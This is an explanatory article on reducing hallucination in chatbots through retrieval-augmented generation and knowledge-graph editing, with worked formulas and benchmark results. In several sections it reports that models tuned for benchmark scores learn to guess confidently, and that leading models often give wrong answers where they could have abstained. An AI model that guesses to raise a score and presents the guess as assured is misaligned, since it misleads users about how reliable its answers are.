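# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Knowledge-Graph Editing Against Hallucination in Dialogue Systems

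## Unsupported statements in chatbot replies and two ways to reduce them

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Their replies are fluent, but some of the claims in them have no basis, such as a court ruling that no court issued or a refund policy the shop never had. Researchers call this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), applies the term both to false content and to content that outside evidence does not support. Methods that work from sources can address only the lack of support, so for these methods a hallucination is a statement in a reply that the relevant evidence does not support.

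Two families of methods try to reduce unsupported statements in chatbot replies. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds passages or facts relevant to the conversation and gives them to the model before it writes. Researchers were already testing this approach on chatbots in 2021. In graph-based editing, the model first drafts a reply, then another component looks up the doubtful parts in a knowledge graph (a store of facts that link people, places, works and other entities) and corrects them. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) aims to correct replies this way.

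In knowledge-graph editing, the system edits the reply and, despite the name, only consults the graph. Changing a model's weights to alter a fact stored in them is a different technique.

### How a model comes to invent things

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the conversation so far, including what it has already written of the reply, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model does this without looking anything up, so whatever it can state about the world comes from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. This is usually called parametric knowledge.

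Suppose a user asks when a small-town museum opened. In the training text, a year often follows "the museum opened in", so a year is the most likely continuation whether or not the model's weights encode the right one. If they do not, the probability is spread over many plausible years, and the decoding rule still picks one. The user reads "1987" in the same assured tone as a date that appeared thousands of times in training.

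The decoding rule, which determines how a model picks each token, affects how often its replies contain hallucinations. Dziri and colleagues took GPT-2, a small early language model, trained it further on conversations paired with facts from a knowledge graph, and drew 300 replies under each of five decoding settings. Three annotators checked whether the conversation and the supplied facts supported each reply, not whether it was true. When the model always took the likeliest token, 21% of replies contained a hallucination, compared with 40% when it drew at random from the twenty likeliest. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the decoding rule. Always taking the likeliest token also produced more generic replies, such as "I don't know about that" (about 10%, against 5% with random drawing). GPT-2 is far weaker than any current chatbot, so these percentages don't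 describe current systems.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will produce some false statements where it cannot tell them from true ones, much as any classifier makes errors on cases it cannot separate. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most benchmarks mark answers simply right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that developers tune for high scores learns to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the widely cited MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give no credit for expressed uncertainty. It also notes that the human raters whose preferences shape a model after its initial training often favour a confident answer over a hedged one.

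*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites one pessimistic and one hopeful result on how far better training could reduce hallucination. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly tracks how often they are right. The proof concerns all possible inputs, so it seems to have little bearing on a chatbot that answers from a fixed set of pages and declines other questions. The calibration finding matters more in practice, because a chatbot needs a usable signal of doubt to decline at the right moments.

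### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of exactly this habit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original form: 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with a short exact answer. The models get no documents and no search tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. With $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions, the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

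$$\text{rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures guessing. It also measures whether answers are true rather than whether evidence supports them, since the model receives no evidence.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

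These rates are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and amounts to about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 also requires its net score, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes as rewarding correct answers, penalising incorrect ones and leaving abstentions unpenalised. A net score of 48 and a rate of 50% imply roughly 65 correct and 17 incorrect answers per hundred. Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

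Subtracting one point for each wrong answer, as the net score does, changes the incentive to guess. A guess with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when $q$ exceeds one half.

Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that the rate on an older version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, which drops questions that had become too easy, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with limited knowledge can still refrain from guessing. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit work with external tools, because it can pass on the questions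 it cannot answer.

### Support and truth

When a system has evidence, its reply can fail to match that evidence or the facts. Faithfulness is agreement with the evidence the system received or cites, and factuality is agreement with the facts, regardless of what evidence the system received.

A reply can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse. For example, a town library's web page might still give a closing time of eight o'clock, although the library changed it to six last month. A chatbot that reads the page and replies "eight" is faithful but wrong. If the user then asks who designed the building, the chatbot might name the right architect from parametric knowledge, even though the page lists only opening hours. That reply is factual but unfaithful. Someone checking it against the page can't tell whether the chatbot made it up, so many systems treat it as an error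 even though it is true.

Some writers use the word more broadly. Alansari and Luqman count a reply as unfaithful when it ignores the user's instructions, for instance by responding to a translation request with something other than a translation. This is a real defect, but giving the chatbot better evidence does not fix it.

### Passages, triples and graphs

A system usually receives evidence as passages or triples. A passage is a stretch of text, often about a paragraph long, from a longer document. It keeps the qualifications that surround a fact ("except on public holidays"), but the model has to read them correctly. A triple states a single fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Triples lose the qualifications but are much easier to check one by one. Triples that share entities form a knowledge graph, with the entities as points and the relations as links between them.

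The small graph below builds on an example conversation about books from Dziri and colleagues' work. The last column counts the links one must follow from *The Witches*, in either direction, to include the fact.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Links from *The Witches* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Witches* | written by | Roald Dahl | 1 |
| *The BFG* | written by | Roald Dahl | 2 |
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | written by | Roald Dahl | 2 |
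| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | has genre | Fantasy | 3 |
| *The Hobbit* | has genre | Fantasy | 4 |

A k-hop subgraph is the part of a graph within k links of a given entity. The 1-hop subgraph around *The Witches* holds one fact, and the 2-hop subgraph holds three, which is enough to answer a question about what else the author wrote. Systems search a subgraph because a full graph may hold millions of facts, nearly all of them irrelevant. Raising k brings in more of what a reply might need, but the number of irrelevant facts grows quickly because, in a real graph, an entity like "Fantasy" would connect to thousands of books.

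A reply can contain two kinds of hallucination relative to such a graph. An extrinsic hallucination adds something absent from the evidence. In Dziri and colleagues' example, a GPT-2 reply about Dahl attributed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* to him, but both are by H. G. Wells and neither appears in the supplied facts. An intrinsic hallucination wrongly combines items that are in the evidence. "Roald Dahl wrote *The Hobbit*" would be one, since the full table contains both the man and the book but no authorship link between them.

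The labels depend on how much evidence the checker can see. The 2-hop subgraph does not include *The Hobbit*, so the same sentence becomes extrinsic. Even a true statement can be an extrinsic hallucination. Dahl wrote *Matilda*, but a reply that mentions it counts as one because the table does not include the book. Alansari and Luqman make the same point with a reply that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reply may be accurate, but the addition is unsupported if the source gives only the author.

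Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones in the GPT-2 experiment. When the model always chose the most likely token, about 18% of replies had only extrinsic hallucinations and 2% had only intrinsic ones. The training conversations may partly explain this, because a model that imitates replies with unsupported additions learns to make such additions itself. Dziri and colleagues found that 55% of the replies in that dataset mention entities that neither the earlier conversation nor the 1-hop subgraph supports.

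### What conversation adds to question answering

A user's latest message to a chatbot may mean little without the earlier conversation, whereas a question-answering system receives self-contained questions. For example, after discussing *The Witches*, a user might ask, "What else did he write?" A search for those words would return almost nothing useful because they don't identify Dahl. The system has to get his name from earlier turns before searching.

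Much of a conversation needs no evidence. "Yes, I loved that one too" makes no claim that a reference work could confirm, and a checker that required a source for every sentence would rule out ordinary courtesy. Many turns contain a pleasantry followed by a fact, so a checker has to separate the two. It must also avoid rewarding a system for replying only with pleasantries, since a reply that states no facts contains no unsupported statements.

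Errors can also carry over between turns, because the model processes its own earlier replies in the same way as the rest of the conversation. If it credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* two turns ago and the user now asks what that book is about, a faithful summary of the novel will leave the false authorship uncorrected. Worse, the system may use the mistake in its next search query.

### The order of work

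A system that combines both families of methods works in a fairly fixed order, and a mistake at one step limits what the later steps can achieve. First, before anyone uses the chatbot, the developers choose which documents or graph it may rely on and who keeps them current. The library page with the old closing time is a failure at this step, and reading the page carefully later can't correct it.

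The system first turns the user's message into a query. For example, "What else did he write?" has to become something like "books written by Roald Dahl". A retriever, which scores stored passages or facts against the query, then returns the best matches. These may still be poor, so the system needs to decide whether they are enough to answer from. If they are not, it should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient. The guessing figures suggest that several leading models will not reliably do this unprompted.

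If the system goes ahead, the model drafts a reply with the evidence as input. It can still fall back on knowledge stored in its parameters or misread the evidence. Correction addresses the errors that remain. A critic, a model that marks unsupported parts of a draft, would flag *The Time Machine* in the reply about Dahl, and a search of the 2-hop subgraph would provide *The BFG* as a replacement.

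The last step is testing, which must check separately whether a statement is supported and whether it is true. When replies cite sources, testing must also distinguish two faults that a hurried reader could confuse. A reference failure is a citation to a source that does not exist or that the reply misdescribes. A content-grounding failure is a citation to a real source that does not support the reply's statement. Finding one requires reading the source.

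## Retrieving passages and generating a reply from them

Retrieval-augmented generation pairs a retriever with a generator, the model that reads the retrieved passages and writes the reply. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method and formulated it mathematically in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system answered single questions, and researchers tested the method in open-ended conversation in 2021. Current assistants retrieve differently, but their generators, like those in the early systems, can mix up facts from different passages.

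### Finding passages by comparing vectors

Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), processed every passage in advance. A second encoder turned each question into a vector of the same length. Both encoders had learned from sets of questions and answers to give a question a vector close to those of the passages that answer it. This method, called dense retrieval, can therefore match a question to a passage without relying on shared words.

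A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real vectors hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about Elvis Presley's songs has the vector (2, 1). A passage about his hit records with the vector (1.5, 1) scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. A passage about his house with the vector (1, 1) scores 3, and one about tennis with the vector (0, 1) scores 1. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, known as the top k. Scoring all 21 million passages for every question would take too long, so the system searches an index that links similar vectors. This search is faster but may occasionally miss a good match.

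The scores also determine how much each passage counts later on. For a question $x$ and a passage $z$, with vectors $\mathbf{q}(x)$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$, the weight is

$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

With k = 2 in the example, scores of 4 and 3 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

An older method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, the best version of Lewis and colleagues' system answered 44.0% correctly with its dense retriever and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 did slightly better than the dense retriever (75.1% against 74.5%) on FEVER, which tests whether a system can judge if Wikipedia supports a claim. FEVER claims mostly concern named entities, which word matching finds well.

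Dense retrieval compresses each passage into one vector before the query is known, so it loses fine distinctions. A re-ranker compares the query and the passage more closely, but it is too slow for millions of passages, so it rescores only a short list from the retriever. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists re-ranking as one of the four stages of a typical system, along with splitting the documents into chunks, computing the vectors and generating the reply.

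The gain from re-ranking can be small. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, measured how often the top five passages included the sentence that a human participant had used at the same point in a conversation. Re-ranking raised the figure from 36.8% to 37.6%. Training the retriever on conversations helped much more, since a retriever trained only on question answering reached 13.8%. These figures probably understate how often retrieval was useful, because many different facts could be relevant at the same point in a conversation about, for example, Elvis Presley.

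### Combining passages by reply or by token

The generator must produce one reply from several passages. Lewis and colleagues defined two ways to do this, and in both the generator reads one passage at a time. Let $y$ be the reply, $y_i$ its $i$-th token and $N$ its length. After reading passage $z$, the generator gives $y_i$ the probability $g_i(z)=p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$, where $y_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before $y_i$.

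RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole reply from each passage, then takes the weighted sum over passages:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}g_i(z)$$

RAG-Token takes the weighted sum at each token, then multiplies the sums together:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,g_i(z)$$

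Under RAG-Sequence, a reply is likely only if at least one passage makes the whole reply likely. RAG-Token can draw on different passages for different tokens, which helps when a reply needs facts from more than one passage. When Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*, another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and the clue named both novels. Each passage had the most influence when the generator began the title mentioned in it, but the passages hardly mattered after a title's first token. The generator could finish the titles from knowledge stored in its parameters, so the passages served partly to help it recall what it had already learned.

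Training requires only questions with correct answers, so nobody has to mark the right passage. It makes the correct answers more probable, which raises the scores of passages that helped. Training changes only the question encoder and the generator, leaving the passage vectors fixed because recomputing 21 million of them would take a lot of processing.

The generator was BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters. With RAG-Sequence it answered 44.5% of the Natural Questions test correctly, against 34.5% for T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters but no retriever. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART without retrieval. They found the RAG-Token clue more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and the BART clue in 7.1%. They checked the clues against trusted outside sources, so they measured whether the clues were true, not whether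 the retrieved passages supported them. An answer can be correct without that support. RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, probably in part from knowledge stored in its parameters.

Replacing the passages a system can retrieve changes its answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the copy from the other year, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

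### How facts from two passages get blended

RAG-Token can also combine facts that don't belong together. Suppose a user asks about a footballer, and the retriever returns two passages about different players, each with a weight of 0.5. The reply consists of a birth year, either "1977" or "1950", and a nationality, either "French" or "English". Given passage A, the generator assigns a probability of 0.9 each to "1977" and "French". Given passage B, it assigns 0.9 each to "1950" and "English". In both cases, the other options get 0.1 each.

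No passage describes an English player born in 1977. RAG-Sequence gives that mixed reply a probability of

$$0.5\,(0.9\times0.1)+0.5\,(0.1\times0.9)=0.09$$

and RAG-Token gives it

$$(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1)\times(0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9)=0.25$$

| Reply | Matches | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, French | Player A | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1950, English | Player B | 0.41 | 0.25 |
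| 1977, English | Nobody | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1950, French | Nobody | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Both mixed replies describe a nonexistent player and are intrinsic hallucinations. If the models sampled replies from these probabilities, RAG-Token would give such a reply half the time and RAG-Sequence 18% of the time.

The passage weights explain the difference. RAG-Token keeps them at 0.5 even after it has written "1977", which is strong evidence for passage A. Bayes' rule would raise passage A's weight to 0.9 and lower the probability of "English" from 0.5 to 0.18. Multiplying 0.18 by the 0.5 for "1977" gives 0.09, the same as the RAG-Sequence figure. The illustration leaves out that a real generator's predictions also depend on the words it has already written, which could reduce or worsen the problem in practice.

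### Reading passages together or turn by turn

Izacard and Grave's Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) encodes each passage separately, along with the conversation, then passes all the results to the decoder, the part of the generator that writes the reply. The decoder can use every passage at once, so it could in principle avoid giving player A the nationality of player B. RAG-Token can't compare passages because it only averages predictions that the generator made from one passage at a time. FiD doesn't train its retriever, so Shuster and colleagues used one they had trained within RAG and called the combination FiD-RAG.

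They also designed RAG-Turn, which searches separately for different turns of a conversation. In their main tests, it searched once for the latest turn and once for everything before it. At every token, the Doc-Then-Turn version combines the passages for each turn, then combines the turns. The Doc-Only version generates a candidate reply for each turn from that turn's passages, then rescores the candidates and keeps the best.

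### Testing retrieval in conversation

Shuster and colleagues tested these designs on two datasets of written chats between crowdworkers, in which one participant could consult Wikipedia. Wizard of Wikipedia has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics. CMU Document Grounded Conversations has 4,112 conversations about 30 films.

The human evaluation used only Wizard of Wikipedia. Each model replied to 100 conversations on topics absent from its training data. Eight researchers from the authors' own lab rated the replies, giving about 180 judgements per model. The raters saw the conversation, the human participant's reply, the knowledge behind that reply, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They marked a hallucination when part of a reply was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas. This criterion mainly tests whether replies are true, since a true statement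 could pass even if no passage supported it.

| System | Passages | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| RAG-Token with re-ranking | 5 | 20.9% | 97.7% | 77.9% | 89.3% |
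| RAG-Turn, Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 15.6% | 94.3% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Only | 5 | 21.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 90.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |

Every form of retrieval cut hallucination by at least two thirds. The differences between the retrieval systems are less certain. With 180 judgements, chance could move a rate near 20% by about six points in either direction, and possibly more if several judgements concern the same reply. When FiD-RAG received 25 passages instead of 5, its rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, which is too large a rise to put down to chance, but RAG-Token's rise from 17.0% to 21.5% could be chance.

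RAG-Token hallucinated more often than RAG-Sequence, as expected if blending passages causes hallucination. But FiD-RAG had the lowest rate, even though it draws on all five passages at once. Combining passages seems to cause less hallucination when the generator can compare them, at least when there are only a few.

Retrieval with RAG-Sequence reduced the share of engaging replies from 85.5% to 71.2%. Shuster and colleagues attribute such losses to models relying too heavily on the retrieved text. With Doc-Only RAG-Turn, the share was 85.0%, but the hallucination rate was more than twice that of RAG-Sequence.

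In one conversation about Elvis Presley, the other participant had just named "Hound Dog" as a favourite. BART without retrieval chose "Love Me Do", a Beatles song from 1962, and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly said that it came out in 1956 and reached number one in the United States. Retrieval doesn't protect against outdated passages, though. Another reply named Thierry Henry as Monaco's current manager because the copy of Wikipedia still listed him in that job.

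### What changed the results

The other experiments relied on automatic scores, chiefly Knowledge F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the text that the human participant consulted. In one experiment, searching with the whole dialogue scored better on every measure than searching with only the last turn. On topics that also appeared in training, it raised Knowledge F1 from 22.3 to 26.0 for RAG-Token and from 23.3 to 27.9 for RAG-Sequence. The gains were smaller on new topics, from 21.0 to 22.7 for RAG-Token and from 21.4 to 24.6 for RAG-Sequence.

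Varying the number of passages over a wider range gave a clearer pattern than the human ratings. As FiD-RAG went from 1 passage to 5, 25, 50 and 100, its Knowledge F1 fell from 28.5 to 27.7, 21.2, 18.0 and 15.9. The last figure is below the 17.7 that BART reached with no passages. RAG-Token declined more slowly, from 27.6 with one passage to 23.9 with fifty. RAG-Sequence stayed between 27.4 and 27.9 throughout, as one would expect of a method that never combines passages within a reply.

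A larger generator did not make better use of the passages. Among three sizes of BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot, Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9 at 90 million parameters to 20.2 at 3 billion, although the larger model predicted the text of the conversations better. Shuster and colleagues suggest that it relied on its conversational fluency instead. Knowledge F1 also varied with the decoding rule. A re-ranked RAG system scored 26.5 with beam search, which looks for the most probable reply overall, and 19.0 when it picked each token at random from the ten most likely. Dziri and colleagues also found that GPT-2 hallucinated more with random sampling.

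RAG-Token's Knowledge F1 on new topics also rose from 22.7 to 26.3 when the search was made easier by limiting it to the opening paragraphs of articles on the dataset's own topics. An early form of repeated search, which drafts a reply and uses it as a second query, gained only 0.9 points, from 26.0 to 26.9.

The study shows that retrieval can greatly reduce false statements in casual conversation, but its results can't predict how often a current assistant would make them. Apart from the BlenderBot comparison, the generators had well under a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them on this same kind of chat. In these chats almost any interesting fact about the topic is a good reply, whereas a customer who asks about a refund needs one particular fact. The study also didn't test whether errors accumulate over a long conversation, and colleagues rated the replies, which may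 have biased the ratings.

### Assistants that run their own searches

Most current systems drop the formulas and put the retrieved passages in the prompt as text, followed by the user's question. The model processes all of this together and generates one reply. Because the calculation doesn't use passage weights, a developer can change the retriever without retraining the model. This approach is closer to FiD than to RAG-Token because the model can compare passages, but the calculation doesn't tie a reply to one passage as RAG-Sequence does.

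A system that searches only once depends heavily on that one query. Suppose a user asks whether the writers of "Hound Dog" wrote anything else that Presley recorded. The question doesn't name the writers, so a search using its words may return only pages about the song. A person looking this up would find the names, Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, then search again and find "Jailhouse Rock".

In agentic search, the model does the same. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe it as a loop over a growing memory $\mathcal{M}_t$, which at first holds only the user's question. At each step the model chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. A search adds its results $o_t$ to the memory:

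$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}_t\cup\{o_t\}$$

The model bases its next choice on everything in the memory, and when it stops, it uses all of the memory to write the reply. A step limit keeps the loop from running forever. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a version in which the model, before each query, writes out what information is still missing.

*LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about recent news. A model may search the web, open a page from the results, or give its final answer, with a standard budget of five queries and five full pages. Commercial assistants have looser limits. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, Claude typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and can run ten or more for a comparison.

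Searching in a loop usually works better than searching once. *SagaScale* (2026), a test built from full-length novels, found that agentic retrieval was more accurate than one-pass retrieval for nearly all the models it covered. Repeated search had gained only one point in 2021, but that older system always used its own draft for the second search, while a current model can choose a query to fill a specific gap. However, one poor query can derail the whole run, according to *SmartSearch* (2026), which trains search agents by rewarding good intermediate queries.

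In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied web search in chatbot products using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per message on average and collected about 43 web addresses. Claude sent just under two and collected about 17. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent them one after another.

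The researchers also gave four models the same 1,000 user messages, with search available. When a model used search, they reran it on the same message with search switched off. Another model then scored how factual the replies were, on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Messages searched, of 1,000 | Factuality without search | Factuality with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
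| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search improved three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often and got slightly worse, but the difference of 0.12 may mean little, because the automatic scores on this study's quality scales came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each model chose different messages to search.

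A reply generated after a search can still include claims that the search results don't support. Amani and colleagues split replies into single claims and checked each against the retrieved pages. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of the pages and probably came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. These claims were also less factual. ChatGPT's scored 2.84, compared with 3.47 for its claims that the adjacent citation supported.

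### Whether more passages still hurt

Too few passages can also cause errors. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on questions that need two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. Retrieval found at least one of the needed passages far more reliably than all of them. For example, if each of three passages has an independent 80% chance of reaching the top k, there is a 99% chance of retrieving at least one but only a 51% chance of retrieving all three. In a pilot sample of 50 questions, missing passages limited accuracy more than poor reading did at realistic values of k.

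Raising k brings in more of the needed passages, but also more misleading ones, which are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured the harm these cause by filling a 128,000-token prompt with one passage that held the answer and many that did not. They varied the share of misleading passages and used random passages or meaningless filler for the rest. Accuracy fell steeply as the misleading share rose from zero to 10%, and only slightly after that. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, for example, 58% of the total loss came by the time the share reached 10%.

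Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input when it produces the next token. Attention weights sum to one, so every passage that attracts some leaves less for the others. If a share $p$ of the distracting text is misleading, the passage with the answer receives

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}$$

Here $a$ is the distracting text's pull on the model's attention if all of it were harmless, $b$ is its pull if all of it were misleading, and $c$ is the pull of everything else in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, $b$ was about 340 times as large as $a$. So when a tenth of the distracting text is misleading ($p=0.1$), that tenth receives about 97% of the attention that goes to distracting text, and adding more misleading text changes little.

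The same effect limits how much filtering can help. As Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, removing misleading passages helped no more than removing random ones. The kind of passage they removed mattered only when almost no misleading ones were left. These results come from open-weight models, two of them small, and from very long prompts. A prompt of that length holds about a thousand passages, so its first tenth is about a hundred misleading ones, more than a typical search returns.

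Small models have trouble even with much shorter prompts. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tested Phi-2, a small model, with the right passage either alone or among 19 near misses. Adding the near misses lowered its accuracy from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of them with passages from far down the ranking raised accuracy only to 30.5%. The four that remained may explain part of the gap if Gao and colleagues are right that the first few near misses cause most of the loss in accuracy.

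*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) looked at questions that a model already answered correctly without help. When a model with 7 billion parameters received ordinary search results for these, it lost 51.2 percentage points. It lost 41.6 points even when the passages were the right ones. Such questions made up 18.5% of the total. On the other 81.5%, retrieval added 8.0 points, so the net effect was

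$$0.815\times8.0-0.185\times51.2\approx-3.0$$

percentage points. The size of the loss may be partly an artefact. The test required an exact match and selected questions on which the model scored 100%, so any correct answer in new words counted as a loss.

*Q-RAG* (2025) found that going from two retrieval steps to three improved the answers of three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, although the extra step also brought in irrelevant passages. The test questions needed facts from more than one passage, so a third search gave another chance to find a missing one. *MUDDLE* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the harm from a retrieved passage depends on how it relates to the query, and that some off-topic documents can even help.

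The evidence that more passages cause errors is weaker for stronger models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a production model could pick out one value among look-alikes. The model was right every time with 100 look-alikes, but only 80% of the time with 300 to 1,000. In the SagaScale test, most models with million-token context windows lost accuracy on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. More passages therefore still hurt some models, but the strongest seem to tolerate far more than 25, the number at which FiD-RAG's hallucination rate had more than doubled.

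Developers have also found ways to give the model less text. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) tests a system that reads the retrieved pages in batches, best matches first, and stops once a batch contains enough to answer. The order matters because models that read irrelevant pages first tended to draw a wrong answer from them. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter the prompt. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a filter can help even if it misses some misleading passages, because it shortens the prompt.

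## Choosing and updating the knowledge source

A retriever can return only what its source contains, so the choice between documents and a knowledge graph limits every later step. Documents usually cover more. Lewis and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia had 21 million passages of 100 words. Wikidata5M, a graph drawn from the volunteer-edited database Wikidata, holds about 21.4 million triples on 4.9 million entities, according to *KG-Infused RAG* (2025). There are about as many triples as passages, but a passage can contain several facts and a triple contains only one. The graph has only about four triples per entity. The advantage of a graph is precision, since a search can return the one fact needed to answer a question without surrounding text that the model might misread.

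### Splitting documents into passages

Developers split documents into pieces because the encoder gives each piece a single vector, and one vector for a whole manual would not match any specific question well. Han, Shomer and colleagues used pieces of about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025).

Splitting a document into passages can separate a claim from its condition. Suppose a shop's returns page reads, "Customers may return any item within 30 days for a full refund. This does not apply to items bought on sale." If the split falls between the two sentences and a customer asks about a refund for a coat bought on sale, the model may receive only the first passage, because the second doesn't mention refunds and may rank too low. The chatbot then promises a refund, which is faithful to the passage it received but contradicts the page.

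*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss of context does most harm on questions that require complex reasoning. To preserve context, developers can overlap neighbouring passages, split documents only at headings, or fetch the text on either side of each match. All of these put more text in the prompt, some of it irrelevant. Another method, RAPTOR, groups related passages and adds model-written summaries of each group to the index. In Han and colleagues' tests, it slightly improved performance on questions that combine facts but reduced it on questions about single facts.

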